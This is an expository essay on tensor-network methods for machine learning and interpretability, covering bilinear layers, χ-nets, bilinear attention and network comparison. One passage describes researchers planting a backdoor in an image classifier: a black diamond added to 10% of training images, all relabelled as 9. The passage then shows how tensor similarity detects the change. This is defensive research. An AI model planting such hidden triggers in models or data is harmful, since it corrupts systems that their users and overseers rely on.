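Grids have enough capacity for a boundary law, but contracting them is slow. The method in *Supervised Learning with Projected Entangled Pair States* contracts the grid one row at a time into a chain and truncates the result. The work per image grows as χ³D⁶, where D is the grid's bond dimension and χ is the chain's, so doubling D alone multiplies the work by 64. Without a convolutional layer, training was also unstable unless all the tensor entries were non-negative.

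Chains require little arithmetic but do not suit graphics processors (GPUs), which are fastest at a few large matrix multiplications. For one black-and-white MNIST image, the chain with bond dimension 20 needs about 310,000 multiplications, compared with 794,000 for the neural network with 1,000 hidden units. But the chain takes 784 steps that must run one after another, while the neural network takes two. Multiplying the chain's matrices in pairs, as in the Shapley calculation, cuts this to ten rounds but takes about 6 million multiplications. Processing many images at once helps, but Valverde and colleagues warn that reducing arithmetic may not save time unless bonds are very small or the program can group the contractions efficiently. An FPGA suits these models better because engineers can lay out its circuits to match the contractions.

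Nonlinear functions cause another problem. ReLU acts on each entry of a vector separately. If the vector is in chain form, there is no general way to apply ReLU by changing the small tensors, so the program has to rebuild the full vector first. This is inconvenient for a layer with 4,096 outputs and impossible for a tensor with 2^784 entries. Valverde and colleagues consider finding a tensor form of these functions probably the most important open technical problem for wider adoption. Entrywise multiplication, which bilinear layers rely on, avoids the problem because squaring every entry of a vector in chain form gives another chain whose bond dimension is at most χ².

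Starting from random tensors may also make training harder. Wang, Liu and Yu (2026), in *Gaussian Universality and Its Breakdown in Tensor-Network Machine Learning*, calculated how the outputs of random, untrained chains are distributed when they are computed from two copies of the chain, as in a Born machine. For long chains with large bonds, outputs that depend on a single site and outputs that depend on every site both follow a bell curve, but with very different widths. With two values per site and a bond dimension of 20, a single-site output typically varies by about 0.035 from one random chain to another, while an output that depends on all 784 sites varies by about 10^−118. Nearly every random chain therefore gives almost the same value for the all-site output, and small changes to the tensors hardly affect it.

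Wang and colleagues did not train any models, so their result bears on training only indirectly. An ordinary computer can store numbers as small as 10^−118, and Moore and colleagues divide each gradient by its own length, so its overall scale doesn't matter. The result is consistent with what Novikov and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found, which is that their chains trained much better from an informed starting point than from random tensors. Other designs may avoid the difficulty, since Valverde and colleagues cite a proof by Barthel and Miao that gradients do not vanish exponentially in certain networks of isometries.

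### Is the gap fundamental?

Valverde and colleagues argue that tensor networks are missing from the state of the art because of how the field developed. In their view, the physicists and mathematicians who led it cared more about formal understanding than about usable software, industrial performance or tests on real problems. Valverde and colleagues compare the field to neural networks before GPUs and backpropagation, when the theory was sound but the infrastructure was missing.

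Some of the evidence supports these models. Most native models are small, few researchers have tried large data sets, and Nie's first attempt at ImageNet matched a well-known convolutional network. On MNIST, the grid's weakness was generalisation, which better training might fix.

But the comparison with early neural networks holds only in part. GPUs let people train existing neural networks at a much larger scale. For a chain or tree tensor network, the bond dimension that image data require may grow exponentially with the width of the image, and faster chips couldn't offset that growth. The tensor networks with the best scores also combined better infrastructure with convolutions, shared tensors or repeated inputs, which are features of the neural networks that researchers wanted them to match.

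Valverde and colleagues also point out that the weight matrices of trained neural networks tend to have low rank, which they take as a sign that tensor networks are the more natural tool. Low-rank weight matrices are a good reason to compress a network layer by layer, but they do not imply that the function the whole network computes has low rank across a cut through its inputs. For example, the product of the 28 small chains above has a rank of 268 million, even though the chains' matrices are tiny.

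The rank limit is therefore fundamental for chains and trees that read each input once, but it seems to matter little for small images of digits or jets of 32 particles, and a lot for generating large images or long texts. One could measure its effect by training Born machines on the same photographs at 28, 56 and 112 pixels across, and recording the bond dimension needed to reach a fixed likelihood per pixel. If Valverde and colleagues are right, better training should keep the required bond dimension manageable. If the boundary law sets the limit instead, the required bond dimension should roughly square each time the width doubles in a chain, and stay about the same in a grid.

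## Can a competitive deep network be built as a tensor network?

Nie's ImageNet model, which uses trillions of copies of its input, resembles an ordinary deep network more than a chain or a grid. Other researchers have started from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and replaced the few parts that do not fit the tensor format. A transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which already fit the format. The main exceptions are the nonlinear function in each MLP layer, which processes every token (a word or part of a word) separately, and the softmax in each attention layer, which moves information between tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors in language models, and nearly all the work it covers there is recent.

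### A layer made of products

An ordinary MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many current language models use a variant called SwiGLU, which computes

D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx).

Here L, R and D are matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. A bilinear layer simply leaves out swish:

D(Lx ⊙ Rx).

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, showed that a layer of this kind is a tensor with three indices applied to two copies of x. Output i is the sum over j and k of B(i, j, k) xⱼxₖ, where

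B(i, j, k) = the sum over h of D(i, h) L(h, j) R(h, k).

With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, B has 134 million entries, while the three matrices that represent it have 3.1 million in total. The layer is therefore already a tensor network.

Sharkey argues for this design by comparing it with ReLU. A ReLU layer multiplies each entry of Wx by 1 if the entry is positive and by 0 otherwise. In general, researchers can find out which entries get a 1 only by running the layer on a particular input. A bilinear layer instead multiplies by the entries of Lx, which are weighted sums of the inputs, so each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with a fixed weight for each pair. Sharkey hoped that researchers could use these weights to understand how a network builds its features (directions in its activations that represent something) without having to list them all, since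 there may be an enormous number. The argument assumes that people can understand large linear maps, and with 512 inputs, each output has 131,328 pair weights.

Because xⱼxₖ = xₖxⱼ, only the average of B(i, j, k) and B(i, k, j) affects the output. A purely quadratic layer also gives the same output for x and −x. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, ran into this limit when they trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers. If the numbers were as likely to be positive as negative, accuracy levelled off at about 50% or lower. Reversing all the signs turns the second-largest number into the second-smallest, so a network that gives both inputs the same output can be right for only one of them. Most designs avoid this by adding a constant 1 as an extra input, which lets the layer include linear terms.

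### Reading one layer from its weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed trained bilinear layers without running them on data. They choose an output direction, such as the one for the digit 5, and collect its pair weights in a symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors v and eigenvalues λ of Q then give the output as a sum of squares:

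output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For example, take an output equal to x₁x₂, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is the logical operation AND. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the sum is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only one input is 1, the two squares cancel. If both are 1, the second square vanishes and the first gives 1.

On MNIST, each digit has 512 eigenvectors, which can be displayed as images. Only a small fraction have eigenvalues large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. An earlier version of this work, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than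 one percentage point of accuracy.

Further experiments tested whether the eigenvectors reveal what a model does. When the researchers trained a model without adding noise to the images, its eigenvectors gave weight to pixels near the edge that digits rarely reach. The researchers used this pattern to build masks that change only those pixels. These masks lowered accuracy more than random rearrangements of them did, and pushed the model towards the intended wrong digit. The researchers had thus used the weights to correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which is the kind of check that the strongest sense of "interpretable" requires.

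The other experiment used a puzzle from an interpretability competition, in which a network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one dominant eigenvector, which matched the hidden picture. Since squaring ignores the sign, the same eigenvector also detects the negative. Other researchers had already solved the puzzle with the original network, so the result confirmed a known answer.

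Language models are harder to analyze because the output directions of a layer in the middle of a network have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found an output feature that makes words such as "good" more likely after a negation. It becomes active when a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature occur together, as in "not bad", but either alone has little effect. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair in the AND example. An approximation using only those two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual value, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

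They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example. In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors approximated most features with a correlation above 0.75 when the features were active, though a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance. The result depended strongly on the autoencoder. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. How simple a layer appears therefore depends partly on the features used to describe it.

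### Stacking layers without losing the tensor

The same analysis becomes impractical in a deeper network. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues applied it to a two-layer network by treating each eigenvector of the top layer as an output direction of the layer below and decomposing it again. With a hidden dimension of 300, this method gives up to 90,000 eigenvectors per digit for two layers and up to 27 million for three.

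*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the entire network as one tensor. Its χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers between an input matrix and an output matrix. Each layer uses two copies of the output below it. If the first layer computes x₁x₂ and the second squares the result, the output is x₁²x₂², a product of four factors that needs four copies of the input. With L layers, the output is a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, and the network unfolds into a binary tree with 2^L leaves. The tree is only a way of analysing the network, which still runs as L ordinary layers.

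Every leaf of this tree is a copy of the whole image, as in Nie's network, so every bond can depend on every pixel. Unlike Stoudenmire's tree, a χ-net therefore doesn't coarse-grain space. Its layers build products of higher degree, and the design doesn't tie them to scales in the image.

Since the unfolded network has no loops, it has an exact canonical form. The algorithm for finding and using it has three steps:

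1. Orthogonalise. Sweep from the input to the output as in a chain, turning each layer into an isometry, but multiply the remainder into both inputs of the next layer. With a hidden dimension of 256, each step factors a 256 × 65,536 matrix, which has a row for every output and a column for every pair of inputs. The last remainder ends up in the output matrix.
2. Diagonalise. Work back down from the output. At each bond, compute a matrix that measures how much each direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network. The isometries below the bond cancel, so only the layers above it enter the calculation. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the bond's directions, ranked by their eigenvalues.
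3. Truncate. Drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and absorb the rest into the tensors on either side.

All the copies of a layer are identical, so the algorithm has to process each layer only once. The work grows as L × h⁴, where h is the hidden dimension. Memory runs out first, because each layer's full tensor has about h³ entries, or 69 billion when h = 4,096.

Ranking directions across the whole network can give a very different result from applying an SVD to each layer. Suppose a layer has two outputs of equal size and the next layer uses only one of them. An SVD of the first layer keeps both, whereas the diagonalisation step gives the unused one an eigenvalue of zero.

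Dooms and colleagues tested this with a three-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They could remove about 70% of the bond dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They also calculated an effective size for each of the four bonds, in which weak directions count for little. Layer-by-layer SVD gave sizes from 83 to 229, while the new algorithm gave 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7. The lowest values are partly due to the added constant 1, which dominates the lower bonds. Without the constant, the effective size was still only about 14 throughout.

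As in a chain, the truncation guarantee applies to the tensor, not the predictions. Here, a direction's effect on the tensor can also differ from its effect on the predictions because the algorithm measures the direction's size as if the eight leaves could hold different images, but in practice they always hold the same one. The measured accuracy is therefore better evidence that the dropped directions were unimportant than the guarantee is.

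The abstract describes χ-nets as having equal accuracy to ordinary networks, but the measured accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 points lower:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The table also suggests that SVHN is a weak test of whether deep networks can be interpreted, because a single bilinear layer scores within 1.6 points of three layers. In the three-layer network, interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers. A product with a constant is a linear term, so these layers mostly computed weighted sums and the third did most of the multiplying. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the third layer's eigenvectors directly back to the pixels, which gave images that clearly resemble digits. This works only if the lower layers are nearly linear, and the researchers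 expect deeper models with more complicated interactions to be harder to interpret.

### Attention without softmax

In ordinary attention, the current token has a query vector q, and each token it can attend to has a key vector k and a value vector v. The model computes q·k for each of these tokens, applies the exponential function, and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The exponential and the division are together called softmax, and neither is a polynomial.

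Bilinear attention gives each token two queries and two keys and uses

weight = (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂).

The attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Two queries, two keys and a value make five factors, each linear in the tokens, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. An attention layer followed by a bilinear layer has degree up to 10, and twelve such pairs have degree up to 10¹². The tensor for a full transformer is therefore far too large to write down, but the small tensors that make it up are ordinary weight matrices.

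The product of two dot products is itself a dot product of longer vectors:

(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where q₁ ⊗ q₂ lists all d² products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. Logan Riggs, an independent researcher and one of the senior authors of the work by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, points out that this allows a more efficient calculation. Instead of comparing every token with every other, a model can add up (k₁ ⊗ k₂)vᵀ as it reads and multiply the running total by each new query. The work is then proportional to nd³ for n tokens, compared with n²d for the usual method, so the new method needs less arithmetic when n exceeds d². Riggs gives the crossover for a head size of 128 as 1,600 tokens, but this is a slip, since 128² is 16,384. At a million tokens, the saving is about 61-fold.

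The saving reduces the head's capacity. Everything the head retrieves from earlier text has to fit into the running total, which has d³ entries, or about 2.1 million for a head size of 128. A bond in a chain imposes the same kind of limit, though usually a much tighter one. Softmax attention has no such fixed limit. A table of bilinear attention weights has rank at most d², whereas a softmax table can have full rank.

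Stacks of bilinear layers also need normalisation. Making the input 10% longer makes the output of one layer 21% longer, and after twelve layers the factor is 1.1^4096, or about 10^169. Transformers usually avoid such growth by dividing each vector by its length before a layer. Division isn't a polynomial operation either, but for a bilinear layer B whose output is added to its input, the result is

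x + B(x/|x|) = (|x|²x + B(x)) / |x|².

The numerator is a polynomial, and the denominator changes only the overall scale, so a stack of such layers can still count as a tensor network. Riggs's language models also normalise the queries and keys, a step that falls outside the tensor-network format.

### What the replacement costs

There is fairly strong evidence that bilinear MLP layers work well in small models. According to Sharkey, Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that they performed at least as well as ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU in models with about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters, all with softmax attention. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data, but each bilinear step was faster, and after equal training time the losses were almost identical (1.337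 and 1.336).

They also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They gradually removed swish from its MLP layers over 120 million tokens, then trained it for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that kept swish and had the same extra training. That is a small gap after so little training, since the original model had been trained on 3 trillion tokens.

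Replacing attention as well is a bigger change, and the main evidence on it comes from Riggs. He trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLP layers with bilinear or softmax attention, and counted how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one, mostly because of its attention layers.

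Several things make the 4% uncertain. Bilinear attention needs a second set of queries and keys, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. Riggs tried to add a softmax baseline that also had extra queries and keys, but it trained so badly that he suspected poor settings or a bug. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it used specialised code, but he compared the models as if their steps took equal time. With one run per combination, random variation could account for part of the difference.

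At the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, the tensor versions did much worse. Other people had tuned Riggs's starting code for softmax attention at exactly that size, which may have put the tensor versions at a disadvantage. He thinks this is a more likely explanation than the tensor versions improving with scale. Allowing for all this, he estimates that the tensor version is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

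At 500 million parameters, a transformer made almost entirely of tensor operations can therefore predict text nearly as well as a standard one. Leading language models are far larger, and nobody seems to have measured how the gap changes with scale. Riggs argues that even a less efficient design could be worth using for narrow tasks where failures have serious consequences, such as driving, if people could understand the models well enough to rely on them.

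### Comparing two networks exactly

Writing whole networks as tensors makes it possible to check, without choosing test inputs, whether two of them compute the same function. For ordinary networks, comparing outputs on a sample of data misses differences that appear only on other inputs. Comparing the weight matrices directly is also unreliable, because reordering the hidden units changes the matrices without changing the function.

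Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine similarity of the two networks' tensors, after averaging over the order of the input indices. If A and B are the symmetric pair-weight matrices of two quadratic functions, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average product of the two outputs is

2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The version of tensor similarity based on this formula is exactly the agreement one would expect on Gaussian inputs. For the functions x₁² and x₂², the formula gives 1, while comparing either function with itself gives 3, so their similarity is ⅓. They depend on different inputs, but both outputs are always positive.

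For deep networks, the calculation starts at the inputs and computes one small matrix per layer, which compares each output of that layer in one network with each output in the other. This is efficient because it never builds the full tensor, but it averages over the order of the indices one layer at a time. For example, two networks can both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, one by multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ and the other by multiplying x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. None of their first-layer products match, so the calculation gives a similarity of 0 even though the functions are identical. In deep networks, a score of 1 still means that the functions are the same up to scale, but a low score may only mean that the networks build the same function in different ways.

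Most of the tests used networks with a single bilinear layer, where this problem does not arise. In the first test, the researchers gave an SVHN classifier a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelling them all as 9. The attack worked on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. They then compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack. The score below is the average similarity within each group minus the average between the groups, so a higher score means clearer separation.

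| What they compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change better than either method available to someone who doesn't know the trigger. The result was even clearer for digit 9, and checking all ten digits would reveal it. Tensor similarity needs a trusted earlier version of the network for comparison. Ordinary further training also changes a network, so a useful control would be the score after the same amount of extra training on clean images.

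A second test, on forgetting, did include a control. The network first learned the digits 0 to 4 and then the others one by one. It then trained further on all ten for a control period, after which the researchers removed 9 from the data and later restored it. The part of the tensor for 9 barely changed during the control period. After 9 was removed, that part again resembled its state before the network had learned the digit, and it had almost no similarity to its states when the network could recognize 9.

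The third network learned to add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they find a general solution based on a few wave frequencies. Tensor similarity showed three stages: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples, because its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

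In these tests, the researchers either caused the change themselves or already knew the kind of solution to look for. In a fourth test, they had no such reference. They saved 101 versions of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no MLP layers during training, and tensor similarity divided the training into several periods that the other measures did not clearly separate. They did not work out what had changed between these periods. The method can show when a network changed and which outputs were affected, but not what the network now does differently.

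The choice of Gaussian inputs is also debatable, since neither photographs nor sentences look like random noise. In a test of small networks on nine kinds of input, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual similarity of the outputs for eight of them. The exception, at 0.61, had one input fixed at −10, which left many weights with no influence on the output. Real text resembles the exception in that the vast majority of possible token sequences never occur, yet a language model's behaviour on those sequences still counts towards its tensor similarity. This is useful for finding hidden triggers, but less useful for judging how the model handles normal text.

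### Why a tensor transformer is still hard to read

Riggs, who has promoted these models as a more interpretable architecture, wrote in 2026 that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer even at the size of GPT-2 small, and so could not present such models as a safe alternative. He also found small language and algorithmic tasks very difficult. He thinks anyone who can't solve an interpretability problem on these models is fundamentally confused about it, because the mathematics is unlikely to get more favourable.

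One obstacle is the number of connections. The χ-net algorithm reduces the number of directions on each bond, but each remaining direction can still depend on every pair of directions in the layer below. A layer with 14 directions on each bond has 105 pairs for each output and 1,470 weights in total, few enough for a person to study with patience. With the 768 directions of GPT-2 small, a layer would have 295,296 pairs for each output and about 227 million weights. Most of these weights were close to zero in the lower layers of the SVHN network, but Riggs reports that the connections between layers are generally dense, which makes it hard to explain later features in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions on each bond could make the connections sparser, and gauge freedom means this would not change the function.

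Rotation alone may not be enough, because SVDs and eigendecompositions give perpendicular directions, and a network's features need not be perpendicular. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are meaningful unit vectors 60 degrees apart. One eigenvector lies halfway between a and b, with eigenvalue 1.5, and the other is perpendicular to it, with eigenvalue 0.5. This decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector is a or b. Pearce and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when many eigenvalues are large. Even a single eigenvector can combine different meanings, because squaring treats a pattern and its negative alike. In their 2024 work, the positive part of one eigenvector for the digit 1 responded to strokes slanting one way, and the negative part responded to strokes slanting another way.

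Because of these difficulties, some researchers now search for a better form of a network instead of analysing the form they are given. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting a model without changing its function until its parts have the shortest possible description. They count an explanation as faithful only if it reproduces each part it covers to within a chosen error, not just the model's final output. This gives researchers something definite to optimise, and tensor networks suit the search because they are easy to rewrite in many forms that compute the same function. But the theory does not guarantee that a large language model has a version short enough for a person to understand.

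If directions no longer have to be perpendicular, we again face the problem of choosing among many possible descriptions. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the activations of an ordinary language model. When two autoencoders differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse features, their individual features agreed by 15–50%, although the spaces those features covered agreed by more than 90% at similar settings. The weights make this comparison exact, but they do not determine which set of features a person should use.

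## Do the lessons apply to ordinary transformers?

Unlike the tensor transformers that Riggs trained, almost all language models in use today have softmax attention and nonlinear MLP layers, so the exact methods for tensor networks don't apply to them directly. Researchers have still tried to apply some of the ideas, by rewriting a trained transformer in tensor form or by looking for coarse-graining that it learned on its own.

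### Where a transformer differs from MERA

A MERA over 1,024 inputs has 512 sites after one layer, 256 after two, and a single site after ten. A transformer that reads 1,024 tokens still has 1,024 vectors after every layer, all of the same length. Each layer also adds its output to its input, so the architecture doesn't force the model to discard information.

Distance also matters less in a transformer. Inputs 250 and 750 of the MERA first affect the same site in about the eighth layer, whereas attention can pass information from token 250 to token 750 in the first layer. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, point out that standard attention scores every pair of tokens with the same weights, however far apart they are. The output at the last token can therefore depend on every earlier position in every layer,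 so no narrow causal cone keeps the calculation small.

Softmax, normalisation and the nonlinear function in the MLP layers cause more trouble, because the exact results rely on everything being sums and products. One can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse on a bond in a tensor network, but can only reorder the hidden units of a ReLU layer or rescale them by positive numbers, since mixing two units changes what ReLU does to them. The sweeps that put a chain in canonical form therefore can't continue through such a layer. An SVD still gives the best approximation of a single weight matrix, but the size of the dropped singular values no longer equals the error in the function that the whole network computes.

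An ordinary transformer gives some exact probabilities but not others. A language model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens gives the exact probability of a complete text. But if the first ten tokens are unknown and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the probability of the rest is a sum over about 10^47 possible openings, and a transformer has no ladder of tensors to contract to shorten the calculation. The entropy across a cut is still defined, because the model's outputs on all possible strings form a huge table, but without small tensors to sweep through, nobody can compute it for strings of realistic length.

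One piece of an attention head does remain a small tensor network. Before softmax, the score for two tokens x and x′ is

xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x′,

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. In a model of width 768 with a head size of 64, this is a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, and its SVD lists exactly which directions in one token match which directions in the other. Softmax limits what one can conclude even here. If a direction adds 5 to the score of every token that a query can attend to, it may have a large singular value, but it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

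### Factorising the trained weights

Some companies compress trained language models by replacing the weight matrices with tensor networks. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) argues that this can also help people understand the models. It is a position paper and contains no experiments. All three authors list an affiliation with Multiverse Computing, which sells this kind of compression.

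A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can be reshaped into a tensor with eight indices. Since 4,096 = 8⁴, four base-eight digits identify each row and four more identify each column. Repeated SVDs then split the tensor into a chain of four smaller tensors, each with one row digit and one column digit. With a bond dimension of 64, the chain has 532,480 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

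Multiplying a vector by this chain takes four steps. Each step applies a small matrix to part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, so the layer becomes a stack of four sparse layers whose intermediate activations pass through the bonds. Hamreras and colleagues expect these activations to represent things relevant to the task, which would let researchers watch a layer build its output in stages. They also suggest building sparse autoencoders from such layers to see how the autoencoder separates features that a single neuron mixes together.

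They acknowledge that the same matrix has many equivalent stacks, since one can apply the four tensors in a different order or use the gauge freedom on a bond. They treat these stacks as complementary views of one computation, but someone interpreting an intermediate activation would still have to choose a stack.

The bond dimensions also depend on how the neurons are numbered. Hamreras and colleagues note that a matrix of full rank can have small bond dimensions. The 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix, for example, has full rank but a dimension of 1 on every bond. Shuffling its rows at random typically raises the dimension of the middle bond to about 2,000. In the hidden layer of an MLP, however, such a shuffle only renumbers the hidden units and need not change what the network computes. A large bond dimension may therefore reflect an arbitrary numbering rather than anything the model learned.

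Valverde and colleagues warn that the interpretability guarantees for native tensor networks need not hold for networks tensorized after training, and that the literature often overlooks this. A chain made from a weight matrix describes one linear step between two nonlinear ones. Its entropy is exact but describes only that matrix, whereas a native network's entropy describes the whole function from input to output. Compressed models also usually need further training to recover accuracy, so the bonds describe a slightly different model from the original. A useful experiment would test whether people can predict the effect of removing a bond direction any better than that of removing an ordinary singular vector of the same matrix.

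### One tensor for each input

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an entire transformer as one tensor by fixing the input first. Once the model has processed a particular text, every nonlinear step has produced definite numbers, and one can treat those numbers as constants:

- In attention, the softmax weights are known, so each output is a fixed weighted sum of the value vectors.
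- Layer normalisation divides by a known number.
- In the MLP, a nonlinear function φ multiplies each hidden value z by φ(z)/z. For example, swish turns 2 into 1.76, so it multiplies that value by 0.88.
- The residual connection adds the identity matrix.

Every step is now a linear map, and composing them gives

output at token i = the sum over j of T(i, j) x_j,

where x_j is the vector for input token j and T(i, j) is a matrix. With 128 tokens and a width of 768, T has about 9.7 billion entries. To get something readable, Atad and colleagues reduce each matrix T(i, j) to one number, either its overall size or how much token j contributed to the actual output at token i.

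T reproduces the model's output on that input exactly, apart from bias terms, which need separate treatment. It is much less reliable for nearby inputs. Suppose part of a model computes x · x, much as attention multiplies a weight by a value when both depend on the input. At x = 3, treating the first factor as a constant gives a multiplier of 3 and the correct answer, 9. At x = 3.1, the same multiplier gives 9.3, while the true answer is 9.61 and the tangent line at x = 3 gives 9.60. Treating attention weights as constants also gives little credit to a token that mainly changes where the model attends.

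Atad and colleagues prove that when the input changes by ε, the error is at most the size of T times the size of ε, plus the change in the model's output. But predicting no change at all would give an error equal to the change in output alone, so the bound doesn't show that T is a good approximation near the original input.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one test, Atad and colleagues masked the tokens that T ranked as most important and measured how much the model's final representation changed. On the image classifier DeiT-Base, the version of T that uses the actual output scored 0.82 (higher is better), while all eight earlier ways of combining attention matrices scored below 0.6. On film reviews with the language model BERT, it scored 0.158, while the others scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that generate text, although T always came first or second.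 Atad and colleagues suggest that these models rely mostly on nearby words, which would make the test less informative.

They also tested whether T captures something general about a relation such as "a teacher typically works at a school". They averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, applied the average to new subjects, and checked whether it gave the same answer as the model, Pythia-1B. For most relations, the average matched the model more often than an earlier linear method did, although both were close to guessing at linking occupations with ages. The average worked on new subjects, so some of the computation must be shared between examples.

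TensorLens uses the notation of tensor networks more than their exact properties. T differs for every input, and it doesn't come with small bonds that could be ranked and truncated. An SVD of T would rank directions for only one text. The largest models tested had about a billion parameters, partly because T takes a lot of memory.

### Transformers trained on data from a tree

A transformer might coarse-grain its input even though its architecture doesn't require it to. This is hard to check on real text, where nobody knows the true hierarchy, so several groups have trained transformers on strings generated by a known tree.

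*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses the random hierarchy model. A root symbol expands into a fixed number of symbols, and each of those expands again, for a fixed number of levels. Every symbol has m equally likely expansions, which the researchers draw at random when they create the grammar, and no two symbols share an expansion. The resulting probabilities form a tree tensor network with non-negative entries and a bond dimension equal to the number of symbols available at each level.

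The correlation between two tokens depends on how far up the tree their nearest common ancestor is. Each extra level divides the mean squared correlation by m². With m = 4, two tokens that share a grandparent but not a parent have a mean squared correlation 16 times smaller than that of two siblings. Because the number of levels grows with the logarithm of distance along the string, the correlations fall roughly as a power of that distance, as in real text.

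These correlations are enough to reveal the hidden symbols. All expansions of the same symbol correlate with the rest of the string in the same way, so a network can group them together, much as the chain for bars and stripes merged two rows that allowed the same continuations. Networks learn the lowest level first, then work upwards. Convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do, because their local, shared filters match the tree and let them use stronger correlations. A built-in hierarchy therefore helps when the data have that hierarchy.

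Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, looked more closely at what each layer does. They generated strings of 16 symbols from a four-level binary tree with four possible symbols. They could also "filter" the hierarchy by cutting off its upper levels. One setting preserved the dependence within blocks of four symbols but made the blocks independent of one another given the root.

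A four-layer transformer trained to fill in one hidden symbol gave probabilities that closely matched the exact ones, which belief propagation computes by passing messages along the tree. The two still corresponded fairly well on random strings unlike the training data. Early in training, the transformer's predictions matched those of an algorithm that ignored most of the hierarchy, and later they matched those of versions that included more and more of it.

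The trained layers also matched the tree's structure. Attention in the first layer mostly linked neighbours, and later layers linked wider blocks. In models trained on filtered data, the attention blocks grew no larger than the blocks of dependence left in the data. The study also used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a hidden symbol from a single token's vector. After each layer, the probes were accurate for ancestors up to about the same level of the tree and less accurate for higher ones. The match was probably cleaner because the model had exactly as many layers as the tree had levels.

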